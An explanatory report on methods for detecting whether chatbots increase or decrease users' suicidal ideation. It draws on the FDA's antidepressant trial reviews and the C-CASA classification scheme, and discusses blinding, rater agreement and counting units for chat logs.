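# Detecting whether a chatbot raises suicidal ideation: methods and lessons from antidepressant trials

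## The question, and what happened with antidepressants

Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, free and at any hour. Elsewhere, a local crisis line or the emergency number can help.

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, and some people tell them that they want to die. Clinicians call thoughts of ending one's life suicidal ideation, which ranges from a passive wish to be dead to a specific plan. Suicidal behaviour means preparatory acts, suicide attempts and deaths by suicide. Families, regulators and developers want to know whether using a chatbot makes suicidal ideation or behaviour more likely. Between 1991 and 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, investigated whether antidepressants were making some patients suicidal. Its methods are the closest precedent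 for studying the same question about chatbots.

### Noticing, replying and effect

People arguing about chatbots and suicide often treat three separate questions as one: whether a chatbot notices that a user is at risk, whether it replies well, and whether using it makes suicidal thoughts more or less likely.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) includes a test of whether ChatGPT notices dangerous chats. OpenAI had promised that its version for teenagers would notify parents of them. The institute's testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Other tests grade the chatbot's replies. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared a new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult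 conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so experts partly disagree about what a good reply is.

A system can do badly at noticing and well at replying. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes a study by Slingshot, the company behind a mental health chatbot called Ash. Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*, reports that clinicians reviewing real conversations found 80 high-risk ones that Ash's safety classifier, the software that flags risk, had missed. In 77 of those 80 the chatbot had given an appropriate crisis response anyway. (Slingshot was testing its own product.)

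Even good replies may not help users. The accepted safe reply is to show the user a crisis line, but Insel points out that little evidence supports this as an intervention. In the one study of uptake, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody verified how many did. A chatbot could therefore pass every test of its replies and leave its users no better off. It could also miss many warning signs and still make people less suicidal than they would have been, by offering company or sensible advice.

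This report is about that last possibility, an effect on the user in either direction. Chatbots have so many users that some will die by suicide, as some people in therapy do. For Insel, the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. Answering it properly requires comparing what happened to users with what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

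A randomised trial is the standard substitute. Researchers assign each participant to treatment or no treatment by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, including in ways researchers cannot measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the treatment is the likely reason. In a drug trial, the comparison group usually takes a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is taking which pill. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff know, so their expectations cannot influence what they report or record.

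### The share of users who mention suicide

The best-known figure on the subject is a company estimate, not a trial result. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

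The user count has since grown by half, to more than 1.2 billion a week. OpenAI gave reporters that figure, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from December 2026. Some people may be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can produce duplicates. If the 0.15% still held, it would now mean 1.8 million people a week, but whether it holds is unknown. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes such cases as rare and gives no new share. The company had warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

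Even a perfectly accurate share would not show whether ChatGPT causes or prevents suicidal thoughts, because it is based only on what people type. Someone who writes about a suicide plan may have had it before opening the app or formed it during the conversation, and both cases are counted the same way.

Comparing the figure with the general population doesn't help either. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group: 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The much lower 0.15% for ChatGPT doesn't show that its users are less prone to suicidal thoughts, because it covers users of every age in a single week and counts only those who put signs of planning or intent into writing, while the 12.6% covers a year of serious thoughts in one young age group.

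The pessimist's reading also fails, because people in distress look for help, so any source of help will have many distressed people around it. Epidemiologists call it confounding by indication when a treatment looks harmful because the people who take it up were already unwell. Insel cites an estimate that about one in two people who kill themselves were receiving mental health treatment at the time, but this does not show that treatment causes half of all suicides.

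Tracking the share over time is not much better. It might fall because the chatbot helps people, but also because users have learned to avoid words that bring up a hotline message, or because several hundred million new users joined for unrelated tasks such as spreadsheets. To measure the chatbot's effect, we would need the rate among the same people had they never used ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's logs don't contain it.

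### How a chatbot might raise or lower suicidal ideation

A chatbot could plausibly reduce suicidal ideation or raise it. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe the attractions: a chatbot is available around the clock, appears private and does not seem to judge, while human care is often expensive, stigmatised or understaffed. They also relay a suggestion that chatbots might act as "gatekeepers", the suicide prevention term for ordinary people with some training in asking about suicide and guiding a person towards help. In a RAND study that Insel cites, 13.1% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7% of those users found the advice at least somewhat helpful. But these ratings measure satisfaction, and a person can be satisfied with a conversation that changes nothing or does harm.

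But the safeguards sometimes fail. OpenAI has acknowledged that they have broken down in long conversations, and that its classifier has sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content it should have blocked. Too much caution may also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a system that cuts off a conversation with someone in crisis has in effect abandoned them, and that this may itself count as harm.

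Companionship is the mechanism whose effect is hardest to predict. The interpersonal theory of suicide, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, holds that a desire for suicide can arise when a person feels both a burden on others and cut off from them. On this theory, a chatbot should lower the risk if it eases loneliness or helps someone rehearse a difficult talk with a parent, and raise it if it takes the place of friends. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a category meant to capture attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The same product could have both effects, on different people or on one person in different months, and reasoning about mechanisms will not show which effect is larger.

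### The antidepressant case

Antidepressants posed a similar puzzle, since a drug that relieves depression ought to make suicide less likely. Clinicians had long believed that the drugs might restore a patient's energy before lifting the mood, leaving a dangerous interval. In 1991 an FDA advisory committee met over concerns about fluoxetine and found no clear evidence of increased risk. In 2003 data from several trials of paroxetine raised the concern again, this time for children and adolescents, and the FDA asked every manufacturer with trials in young people to search its records for suicidal events. Two advisory committees met jointly in 2004 to consider the results, which showed that the risk was about twice as high on the drugs as on placebo. They asked for a review of the trials in adults and recommended a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest label warning, which took effect early in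 2005. In December 2006 a committee heard that the risk in adults under 25 approached that in children, and in 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults. Because critics feared that the warning was putting people off treatment, the FDA also added wording that depression is itself a strong predictor of suicide.

The FDA's adult review, *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009), pooled 372 double-blind, placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants, eight of whom died by suicide. Eight deaths were too few to support a conclusion about deaths, so the FDA used a broader main outcome, suicidality, which includes both ideation and behaviour. Raters classified each event using the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA). Self-injury without any wish to die, which some people use to relieve emotional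 pain, does not count as suicidality. Of the 530 people with a suicidal event, 378 had ideation alone.

The under-25s with psychiatric conditions make a useful worked example of the statistics. Among 4,780 who took an antidepressant, 64 had suicidal ideation or behaviour, a risk of 13.4 in 1,000. Among 2,621 on placebo, 21 did, or 8.0 in 1,000. The relative risk is one risk divided by the other:

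13.4 ÷ 8.0 ≈ 1.67

So the risk was about two-thirds higher on the drug, which amounts to about five extra people in every 1,000. The absolute difference can't be worked out from the relative risk alone.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of risks. Odds are the number of people with an event divided by the number without one, so the odds ratio here is 64/4,716 divided by 21/2,600, or 1.68. When events are rare, as they are here, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal. Stone and colleagues published a slightly different odds ratio, 1.62, because they compared drug with placebo within each trial before combining the trials.

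The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.97 to 2.71. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups. The data are compatible with anything from a 3% reduction in the odds to a near-tripling, but they fit an increase much better.

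When suicidal behaviour and ideation were analysed separately, the odds ratio was 2.30 (interval 1.04 to 5.09) for behaviour and 1.19 (0.61 to 2.35) for ideation. The estimate for behaviour rests on 40 people in all, so it is uncertain. Still, researchers who had asked these young adults only about their thoughts might have been wrongly reassured. Measuring a chatbot's effect by counting expressions of ideation could mislead in the same way.

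Stone and colleagues concluded that the drugs might have two separate effects, promoting suicidal thoughts or acts in some patients while relieving depression, and the suicidal thoughts that go with it, in others. Across all adults with psychiatric conditions, the odds ratio for suicidality was 0.83, which on its own suggests mild protection. A similar average for chatbots would also be consistent with harm to a minority of users.

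### Where the comparison with a drug is weak

ChatGPT can change during a trial, whereas a tablet of a given strength stays the same for every patient throughout. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI compared a version of GPT-5 labelled 3 October with one it had released on 15 August, seven weeks earlier. By May 2026 the default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. Most of the adult antidepressant trials lasted eight to ten weeks. A chatbot trial of that length could easily start with one version and finish with another, and its result would then apply to a mixture of versions that nobody can use any more.

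Chatbots also adapt to the person, so two people who send the same message may get different answers. OpenAI, for example, has introduced "safety summaries", short notes on worrying conversations that ChatGPT can draw on in later ones. In a drug trial, doctors set the dose, but chatbot users decide how long to talk. Someone who is getting worse may talk for longer, so heavy use could be associated with suicidal thoughts even if the chatbot had caused none of them. There is also no obvious placebo, because it is hard to imagine a conversation with the active ingredient removed, and people generally know whether they have been talking to a chatbot.

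Doctors prescribe antidepressants for a condition, but people use ChatGPT for nearly everything, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users take on a broader range of tasks over time. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and coding help 4.6%. This variety could make an overall result misleading, as the antidepressant trials suggest. Some of them tested the drugs for non-psychiatric conditions, and only 19 of the 22,024 participants in those trials had suicidal ideation or behaviour. Stone and colleagues left this group out of the later analyses, partly because the psychiatric patients would have dominated any combined estimate, and readers might have wrongly applied it to everyone else. A study of all chatbot users would have the same problem, because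 most participants would have no event and the result would depend on a small and unusual group. That group might include people at the highest risk, whom placebo-controlled trials almost never enrol.

The FDA also had a large advantage because US law gave it a record of virtually every company-sponsored trial in the country, often with the original data, so it could check what the manufacturers sent. Regulators have no comparable archive of trials for general-purpose chatbots, which, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, came into use as mental health support without clinical validation or coordinated oversight. Even with its archive, the FDA could not compare the trials immediately. They had asked participants only general questions about side effects, so somebody first had to go back through the records and decide which events were suicidal.

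## How the FDA classified suicidal events in old trial records

The companies ran these trials to test whether antidepressants worked, and there was no agreed way to label suicidal events. The local investigator described what had happened, and the company gave it a standard label. While reviewing trials of paroxetine in children, FDA medical officer Andrew Mosholder noticed that some events labelled "emotional lability", a term for rapid changes of mood, involved suicidal behaviour or ideation, as he told the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2004. The FDA asked the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, to clarify, and in May 2003 the company sent figures that reopened the question of whether antidepressants could cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour. When the FDA looked at other antidepressants, it also found events wrongly labelled as suicidal, including a patient's slap to her own face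 that the company had recorded as a suicide attempt.

Wrong labels can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people on a drug and 10 of 1,000 on placebo have a suicidal event, a relative risk of 2. If the company mislabels ten accidents in each group as suicidal, the totals become 30 and 20 and the relative risk falls to 1.5. If all ten accidents happen in the drug group, perhaps because the drug makes people dizzy, the totals become 30 and 10 and the relative risk rises to 3. The FDA worried about both errors because a false alarm could lead it to restrict useful medicines and an underestimate would leave patients in danger. It therefore asked Kelly Posner's team at Columbia University to have every possibly suicidal event reclassified, and the team developed C-CASA to do this.

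### From the database to the raters

The records came from 25 trials of nine antidepressants, which ran between 1983 and 2004 and included 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. Each drug company first searched its database for word fragments that might indicate self-harm. Because "gas" also matched "gastrointestinal", for example, the FDA let the companies discard such obvious false matches. The searches produced 114 possibly suicidal events. The companies also marked the events they considered suicide attempts, although the FDA had not given them a definition of an attempt.

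The FDA suspected that the companies had missed some events. Its published analysis, *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006), explains that the agency widened the search to make sure the list was complete. The companies now had to include all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events. In drug regulation, a serious adverse event is one that kills the patient, threatens life, or leads to or prolongs a hospital stay. The wider search brought the total to 427. The extra events also made the review fairer. If the raters had seen only cases that a company already considered suicidal, they would have known what the company thought of each one. They had to judge each case on its details because the list also included ordinary accidents and illnesses.

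The company then wrote a short narrative of each event, using the forms on which trial staff had recorded the patient's progress and other sources such as hospital records. If the information was available, the narrative gave the patient's age and sex, earlier suicidal thoughts or acts, current stresses and family history of suicide.

Before anyone rated the narratives, the FDA removed information that might reveal the treatment: the names of the drug and the company, the patient's identification number and diagnosis, and whether the patient was on the drug or placebo. It also removed every other medicine the patient was taking, because a medicine given for a side effect can reveal the drug that caused it. The Columbia team then deleted the labels that investigators and companies had given each event, including whether they had called it serious, because a rater who read "suicide attempt"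 might simply have agreed.

Nine experts on suicide rated the events, with three experts independently rating each one. None of the nine worked for Columbia or had taken part in the trials. Each of the 84 possible trios shared five cases, so every expert overlapped with every other and the team could tell an unusually strict rater from an unusually difficult case. The experts had trained on the same definitions and practice cases. They could ask a trainer how to apply the scheme but could not discuss particular events. When a trio disagreed, its members received the narrative again. If they still disagreed, another expert led a discussion among them, and any event on which they could not agree was to count as indeterminate.

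### The eight categories

C-CASA covers everything from a wish to be dead to death by suicide, because earlier research had linked the milder end of that range to the more severe end. For example, severe or persistent ideation predicts later attempts. The scheme also has categories for events that are not suicidal and for events that cannot be classified either way. The definitions below follow *Suicidality and divalproex sodium* (Redden, Pritchett and colleagues, 2011), a study in which the drug company Abbott applied the scheme to its own epilepsy drug.

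| Category | Meaning | Use in the FDA's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | A fatal self-inflicted injury, with at least some intent to die | Main outcome |
| Suicide attempt | A potentially harmful act against oneself, with at least some intent to die, whether or not it causes injury | Main outcome |
| Preparatory act | A step towards self-injury that the person or someone else stops before harm can begin | Main outcome |
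| Suicidal ideation | Thoughts of wanting to be dead or of killing oneself, without preparation | Main outcome |
| Self-injury, intent unknown | A clear injury or risk of injury, but no way to tell whether the person wanted to die | Broader outcome only |
| Not enough information | Reason to suspect suicidality, but the event may have been something else | Broader outcome only |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | An act meant only to relieve distress or to change something in other people or the surroundings | Excluded |
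| Other | An accident, an illness or a psychiatric symptom, with no sign of suicidality or deliberate self-injury | Excluded |

Some documents list nine codes, because they divide "not enough information" into fatal and non-fatal events.

The hardest decisions were about intent, which can be the only difference between a suicide attempt and non-suicidal self-injury. Many narratives didn't state the patient's intent, and some patients had denied suicidal intent. C-CASA therefore lets a rater infer intent from a single striking fact if the act was so dangerous and so clearly deliberate that no other purpose is believable. Otherwise, the rater needs two weaker pieces of evidence, such as the nature of the injury, an earlier attempt, a history of self-injury or a family history of suicide.

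Under these rules, two patients can do the same thing and receive different codes because only one of them has attempted suicide before, or because both have but only one company included the earlier attempt in the narrative. In a randomised trial, patients with such histories will be spread across both groups, so this should not favour the drug or the placebo, but it does affect how many attempts the raters find.

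The boundary between an attempt and a preparatory act is also partly a matter of convention. *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*, an Australian study of emergency department records, used two definitions of an attempt, one with preparatory acts and one without. The boundary did not affect the FDA's main outcome, which included both attempts and preparatory acts. The agency also ran the analysis with the two uncertain categories added, as a worst case.

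Most of the 427 events were left out of both analyses. Hammad and colleagues report that 260 were unrelated to suicidality and 11 were self-injury without suicidal intent. The FDA kept only the most severe event for each patient and dropped 21 that happened outside the treatment period, which left 109 patients. A different group of raters had classified the events in a federally funded trial of fluoxetine, which added 11 patients. Of these 120 patients, 89 met the main definition.

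A single trial has so few events that the choice of categories can change its results. In one paroxetine trial, with about 90 patients in each group, four patients on the drug and one on placebo met the main definition. Adding the uncertain cases raised the drug group's count to seven and left the placebo group's at one.

### How well the raters agreed

All three raters chose the same category for 366 of the 427 events, or 85.7%. Two of the three agreed on another 59, and all three differed on only two. The raters settled every disagreement through discussion.

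However, simple percentages can overstate how well raters agree, because some matches happen by chance. About 61% of the events were accidents, illnesses or other things unrelated to suicide. Two people who each put 61% of the narratives in that category at random would both choose it 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). The team therefore also reported two statistics that chance agreement inflates less.

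The intraclass correlation coefficient is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between events:

variation between events ÷ (variation between events + variation between raters + random error)

The measure of agreement between raters would be 1 if every difference in the ratings reflected a difference between events, and close to 0 if the ratings depended only on who was rating and on chance. The team calculated it separately for each of the seven categories in use (no patient in these trials had died by suicide, so that category was unused), and the median was 0.89. For a typical category, then, about a ninth of the variation came from the raters or from chance.

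The other statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much better two sets of ratings agree than they would by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an audit, four FDA reviewers rated 15% of the narratives again, using a sample that deliberately included a large share of difficult cases. The reviewers were two paediatricians, a pharmacist and a psychiatrist, and none was a specialist in suicide. They agreed with the experts 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The two results imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 31% of the narratives, since (0.89 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.84.

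The audit is more persuasive because it shows that people outside the field can learn the scheme and reach the same answers as the experts on hard cases. But both statistics measure only consistency. The auditors had the same training as the experts and read the same narratives, so a misleading narrative would have led both groups to the same wrong answer.

### More events, but fewer attempts

The companies had identified 114 possibly suicidal events. The experts added 26 and removed 12, for a total of 128. Half of the added events were suicidal ideation. The rest were one attempt, one preparatory act, four self-injuries with unknown intent and seven cases with too little information to decide. Of the removed events, nine were self-injury without suicidal intent, two were psychiatric symptoms and one was an accident.

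Of the 78 events that the companies had called suicide attempts, the experts moved 45 to other categories. They also added the one attempt that the companies had missed, which brought the total for the same set of patients to 34.

The totals moved in opposite directions because the companies had made two different mistakes. They had searched by the wording of the original label, so they missed events described in general psychiatric terms. For example, an 11-year-old threatened to harm himself and was hospitalized, but both the investigator and the company recorded only a worsening of major depressive disorder. The experts coded the event as a preparatory act. The companies also tended to label any event they found involving self-harm as an attempt, including some cases of ideation alone. The reclassification corrected these mistakes by widening the search and requiring evidence of intent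 before an event was called an attempt.

The kappa values for agreement between the companies and the experts fit this explanation. The companies were fairly good at identifying possibly suicidal events (kappa 0.77) but poor at classifying them (kappa 0.53 on whether an event was an attempt).

Posner has given a higher error rate than these figures suggest. *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010), the Institute of Medicine's summary of a workshop on suicidality in drug trials, reports her statement that the companies had misclassified a third of cases. That figure comes from dividing the 38 additions and removals by the original 114 events, but 26 of the 38 were additions that had never been among the 114. The experts rejected only about one in ten of the events that the companies had identified as possibly suicidal. However, the one-third figure leaves out most of the events wrongly labeled as suicide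 attempts, because the experts relabeled them but kept them on the list.

Reclassifying the events barely changed the FDA's conclusion about children with depression. Before the experts began, Mosholder had used the companies' labels and found that serious suicidal events in the depression trials were 1.9 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo. The analysis of the reclassified events, finished in July 2004, gave a ratio of 1.8, with a narrower confidence interval. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the second covers a differently defined set of events, but both were statistically significant.

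Those months of work became a political issue. The FDA had decided that the original data were not good enough for a definitive analysis, and it did not let Mosholder present his findings to its advisers in February 2004. At the House hearing that September, Representative Jan Schakowsky called this an "apparent suppression of information". Representative Edward Markey argued that the advisers should have seen the analysis even if it was wrong. I think Markey's argument is good. Reclassifying the events was worthwhile because nobody could have known in advance that the ratio would hold up, but the FDA could have shown its advisers the provisional figure and explained its flaws. In March 2004, without waiting for the experts, the FDA did advise doctors to watch patients on antidepressants for worsening depression or suicidality.

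### What the raters could not recover

The experts had only narratives written years earlier, which the companies had chosen and written and which often gave little detail, especially about intent. Chance also affected which cases were found. The 11-year-old's case came to light only because his hospital stay had made it a serious adverse event. If he had made the same threat and gone home, the search would have missed it because nothing in the label would have matched. Classification also could not correct for patients on the drug having more occasions to mention suicidal thoughts than patients on placebo.

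In the trials of Abbott's drug that Redden and colleagues studied, nine people taking the drug had suicidal ideation, but for eight of them the recorded event was simply "depression". The company had to go back to trial forms, hospital records and psychiatric rating scales for the details. The ninth person's entry describes fleeting thoughts of wanting to hurt himself and adds "non-suicidal" in brackets, yet the event counted as suicidal ideation. That decision may have been reasonable given the full narrative, but the published description does not fit C-CASA's definition. Only 11 people on the drug had any suicidal event, so this one doubtful case is 9% of the total.

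### When the companies did the classifying

For the adult trials, the FDA made the companies responsible for classifying events. The trials had roughly 100,000 participants, so it was impractical for the FDA to examine every possible event in detail, according to the agency's review, which accompanied Laughren (2006), *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)*. The companies searched their own databases, wrote the narratives, removed details that could reveal the treatment, and arranged the ratings. They submitted one code per participant, for the most severe event, and did not have to send the narratives to the FDA.

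Much of the original procedure stayed the same. Stone and colleagues report that three trained raters classified each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. When they disagreed, a fourth rater led the discussion. The companies hired contractors experienced with C-CASA, either to do the rating or to train company staff. FDA staff also looked through the search results that the companies had discarded as irrelevant.

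Critics objected before the advisory committee had met. *Two Press Briefings Scheduled December 12, 2006* (2006), a notice from the Alliance for Human Research Protection, an American advocacy group, dismisses the review as a "slipshod exercise" based on "partial data supplied and coded by drug companies". The group complained that the FDA had not published the data for others to check, and that companies had failed to hand over all their trials in the past. It also noted that a British analysis had counted 16 suicides among some 40,000 participants, while the FDA had found eight among almost 100,000. Different rules about which trials and days to include could produce such a gap, as could missing deaths.

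The alliance specifically objected to the FDA's rule that companies leave out events that happened more than a day after a participant stopped treatment. It argued that stopping an antidepressant is itself a dangerous time, so the rule would hide any harm from withdrawal. Hammad and colleagues had defended the same rule for the children's trials because, once treatment ended, some patients stayed on the drug, some switched to another and some stopped abruptly, so later events could no longer be attributed to one treatment. That is a sound reason for leaving these events out of the main comparison, but it means that the analysis provides almost no evidence about withdrawal. The FDA did ask for all deaths up to 90 days after the planned end of treatment, to check whether people who left a trial early had died later.

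The complaint about company coding is serious, but blinding limits how much a biased company could distort the results. Raters who do not know which patients took the drug cannot selectively favor it. If they were reluctant to call anything suicidal, they would miss events in both groups, which would lower the counts without necessarily changing the ratio between them. Bias could more easily enter earlier, when someone decides which search results to discard and what to put in each narrative. The FDA's instructions were to include the patient's treatment group in the original narrative and blank it out before rating, so the person writing it could have known who was on the drug.

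Stone and colleagues replied that the FDA already held reports of almost all these trials and could compare them with what the companies sent. Its staff checked the number of participants in each group, their characteristics, the drugs, and the number and timing of adverse events. None of those checks would reveal whether a company had coded a suicide attempt as an accident. For that, the FDA would have had to read a sample of the narratives, as its four auditors had done for the children's trials. It had told the companies that it might ask for a random sample, but its reviewers wrote in 2006 that they had not tried to verify the classifications independently.

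## Finding and classifying suicidal statements in chat logs

Chat logs contain the person's own words, complete and in order, which the FDA's raters did not have. Nobody has to summarise them years later, and this avoids most of the dispute about who wrote the narratives. The rest of the FDA's procedure carries over fairly well. Researchers would search widely, hide anything that reveals which version of the chatbot a person used, have several trained people code each case independently, and keep the most severe code for each person.

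The search has to be wide because people often write about suicide indirectly. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), the Slingshot study that Insel described, reports that one user of Ash had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in that code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages, and a search for words such as "suicide" would have missed them too. A better search would combine key words, a classifier and a random sample of the chats that neither had flagged. The random chats would also keep raters from assuming that every case is suicidal, as the ordinary accidents in the FDA's list did.

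Hiding the chatbot version from raters is harder than hiding the name of a drug. Dates and model names are easy to delete, but raters may still recognise a version by its style or by how often it shows a crisis line. Raters could read only the user's messages, but then they could not interpret a "yes" without the question before it. As a compromise, they can code the user's messages alone, code them again alongside neutral summaries of the chatbot's replies, and record any changes. Whoever writes the summaries should not know what the study is comparing.

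Even with perfect blinding, researchers can't use coded chat logs to compare people who use a chatbot with people who never do, because the second group leaves no transcripts. They can only use the logs to compare versions of a chatbot.

### Coding six messages

The C-CASA categories need little change for chat. In the table, each invented message is the only relevant one in its chat.

| Message | Code | Reason |
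|---|---|---|
| "This commute is going to kill me." | Other | Figure of speech |
| "My detective admits she has thought about ending her life. Can you make her dialogue less stiff?" | Other | Fiction, with no sign that it describes the user |
| "My roommate says he doesn't want to be here any more. How do I talk to him?" | Other | The possible ideation is the roommate's |
| "I was suicidal at 19. I'm 31 now and want to write about it." | Other, with the history noted | The episode ended long before the study |
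| "Some nights I hope I just won't wake up." | Suicidal ideation | A passive wish to be dead |
| "I've decided to end my life." | Suicidal ideation, with intent | A stated decision, but no preparation |

C-CASA gives the last two messages the same code, although the last is much more urgent, so a transcript study should mark intent separately. From most to least severe, the categories would then be attempts, preparatory acts, ideation with intent, and ideation without intent. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* (Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) used C-CASA's order on hospital notes, ranking the two uncertain categories below ideation but above self-injury without suicidal intent.

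More context can change how a message is coded. If the novelist later writes that the detective is really herself, the second message is recoded as suicidal ideation. A denial doesn't rule out ideation, since Saltz and Leibowicz cite a writer who told a chatbot he was not suicidal during a period of active ideation.

Some messages will remain too ambiguous to classify. Yesim Keskin tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 short clinical vignettes. One was about a person who had been wondering about death, but not about how or when it would happen. Its official label was ideation without a plan. Gemini answered with a passage on the biology and customs of dying, which Keskin counts as a serious miss. But a human rater who saw only the vignette could reasonably have chosen "not enough information".

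Raters will probably classify many statements as uncertain. The FDA's raters could infer intent from an injury, an earlier attempt or a family history, but most chats mention none of these, and a rater can't ask the user questions. Researchers should run the analysis both with and without the uncertain cases, as the FDA did.

Safety software often treats an uncertain sign of crisis as a real one, as does the filter that Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. This may be sensible when a mistake only means an unnecessary hotline message, but a study that did the same would record suicidal events where information was missing.

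A log also ends when the user stops typing, and its last line could be the same whether the person went to bed, went to hospital or died. Researchers can therefore find statements about suicide in logs, and sometimes a user's own report of an attempt, but they cannot use logs to count deaths.

### Messages, conversations or people

The rate of suicidal statements depends heavily on whether researchers count users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week, and each has five conversations of 20 messages. Two people express suicidal ideation, one in a single message and the other in 29 messages spread over four conversations. The rate is then 0.2% of users, 0.1% of conversations or 0.03% of messages.

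| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 30 of 100,000 | 0.03% |
| Conversation | 5 of 5,000 | 0.1% |
| User-week (one person in one week) | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% |

If a new version shows a crisis line and changes the subject, the second person might write nine such messages instead of 29. The message rate would fall by two-thirds, although the same two people would still be having suicidal thoughts. A version that encouraged people to talk would raise the rate even if no more people were having suicidal thoughts.

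OpenAI has published two figures, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. Neither can be converted into the other, because they use different units and only the second includes implicit signs. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise, misreported the 0.15% as a share of conversations, and so gave 1.2 million conversations instead of 1.2 million people.

The person is the best unit for measuring an effect, because a trial assigns people and 29 messages from one person are not 29 independent events. User-weeks are useful for seeing when events happen, but adding them up does not give a reliable yearly figure, since the same people may be counted in many weeks. If 0.15% of users wrote about suicide each week, the yearly share would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week and 7.8% if they were different people each week.

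### New, worsened or already there

Many people will already feel suicidal when they first open a chatbot, so researchers need a baseline. For people switched from one version to another, the baseline could be the month before the switch. New users have no earlier log, so their first conversation is the best available baseline.

An event is new if the person expressed no suicidal ideation or behaviour during the baseline but does so later. It is worsened if the later code is more severe than any in the baseline. A person who expresses a wish to be dead in both week one, during the baseline, and week five has a continuing problem but no new event. If that person states an intention to die in week five, the event is worsened. Because a chatbot might also help, researchers should record decreases in severity as well.

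Suicidal ideation can predate a user's first statement about it. Some people need weeks before they confide in anyone, and a chatbot that seems trustworthy might lead them to disclose thoughts they already had.

Researchers also need to read across conversations. OpenAI notes that a request in one chat may look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier chat. Its safety summaries are meant to carry that context into later conversations, and they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's tests. That score is good, but raters should still have the original text.

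Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm. A baseline of suicidal statements from those early years would therefore require searching old logs, if they still exist.

### How classifiers work, and how well people agree

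Chat logs contain too much text to classify without some automation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers just 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, but their logs contained 391,562 messages.

A classifier is a program that scores how well a piece of text fits a category. Its operator chooses a threshold, and the program flags any text that scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold usually raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

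Moore and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each message from 0 to 10 on each of 28 codes, with the three previous messages as context. Most codes applied if the score was at least seven, but codes about harm required at least nine, to reduce false alarms. The team counted 69 user messages expressing suicidal thoughts. This count can't be generalized to ordinary users, because the team had looked for people whose chats had gone badly.

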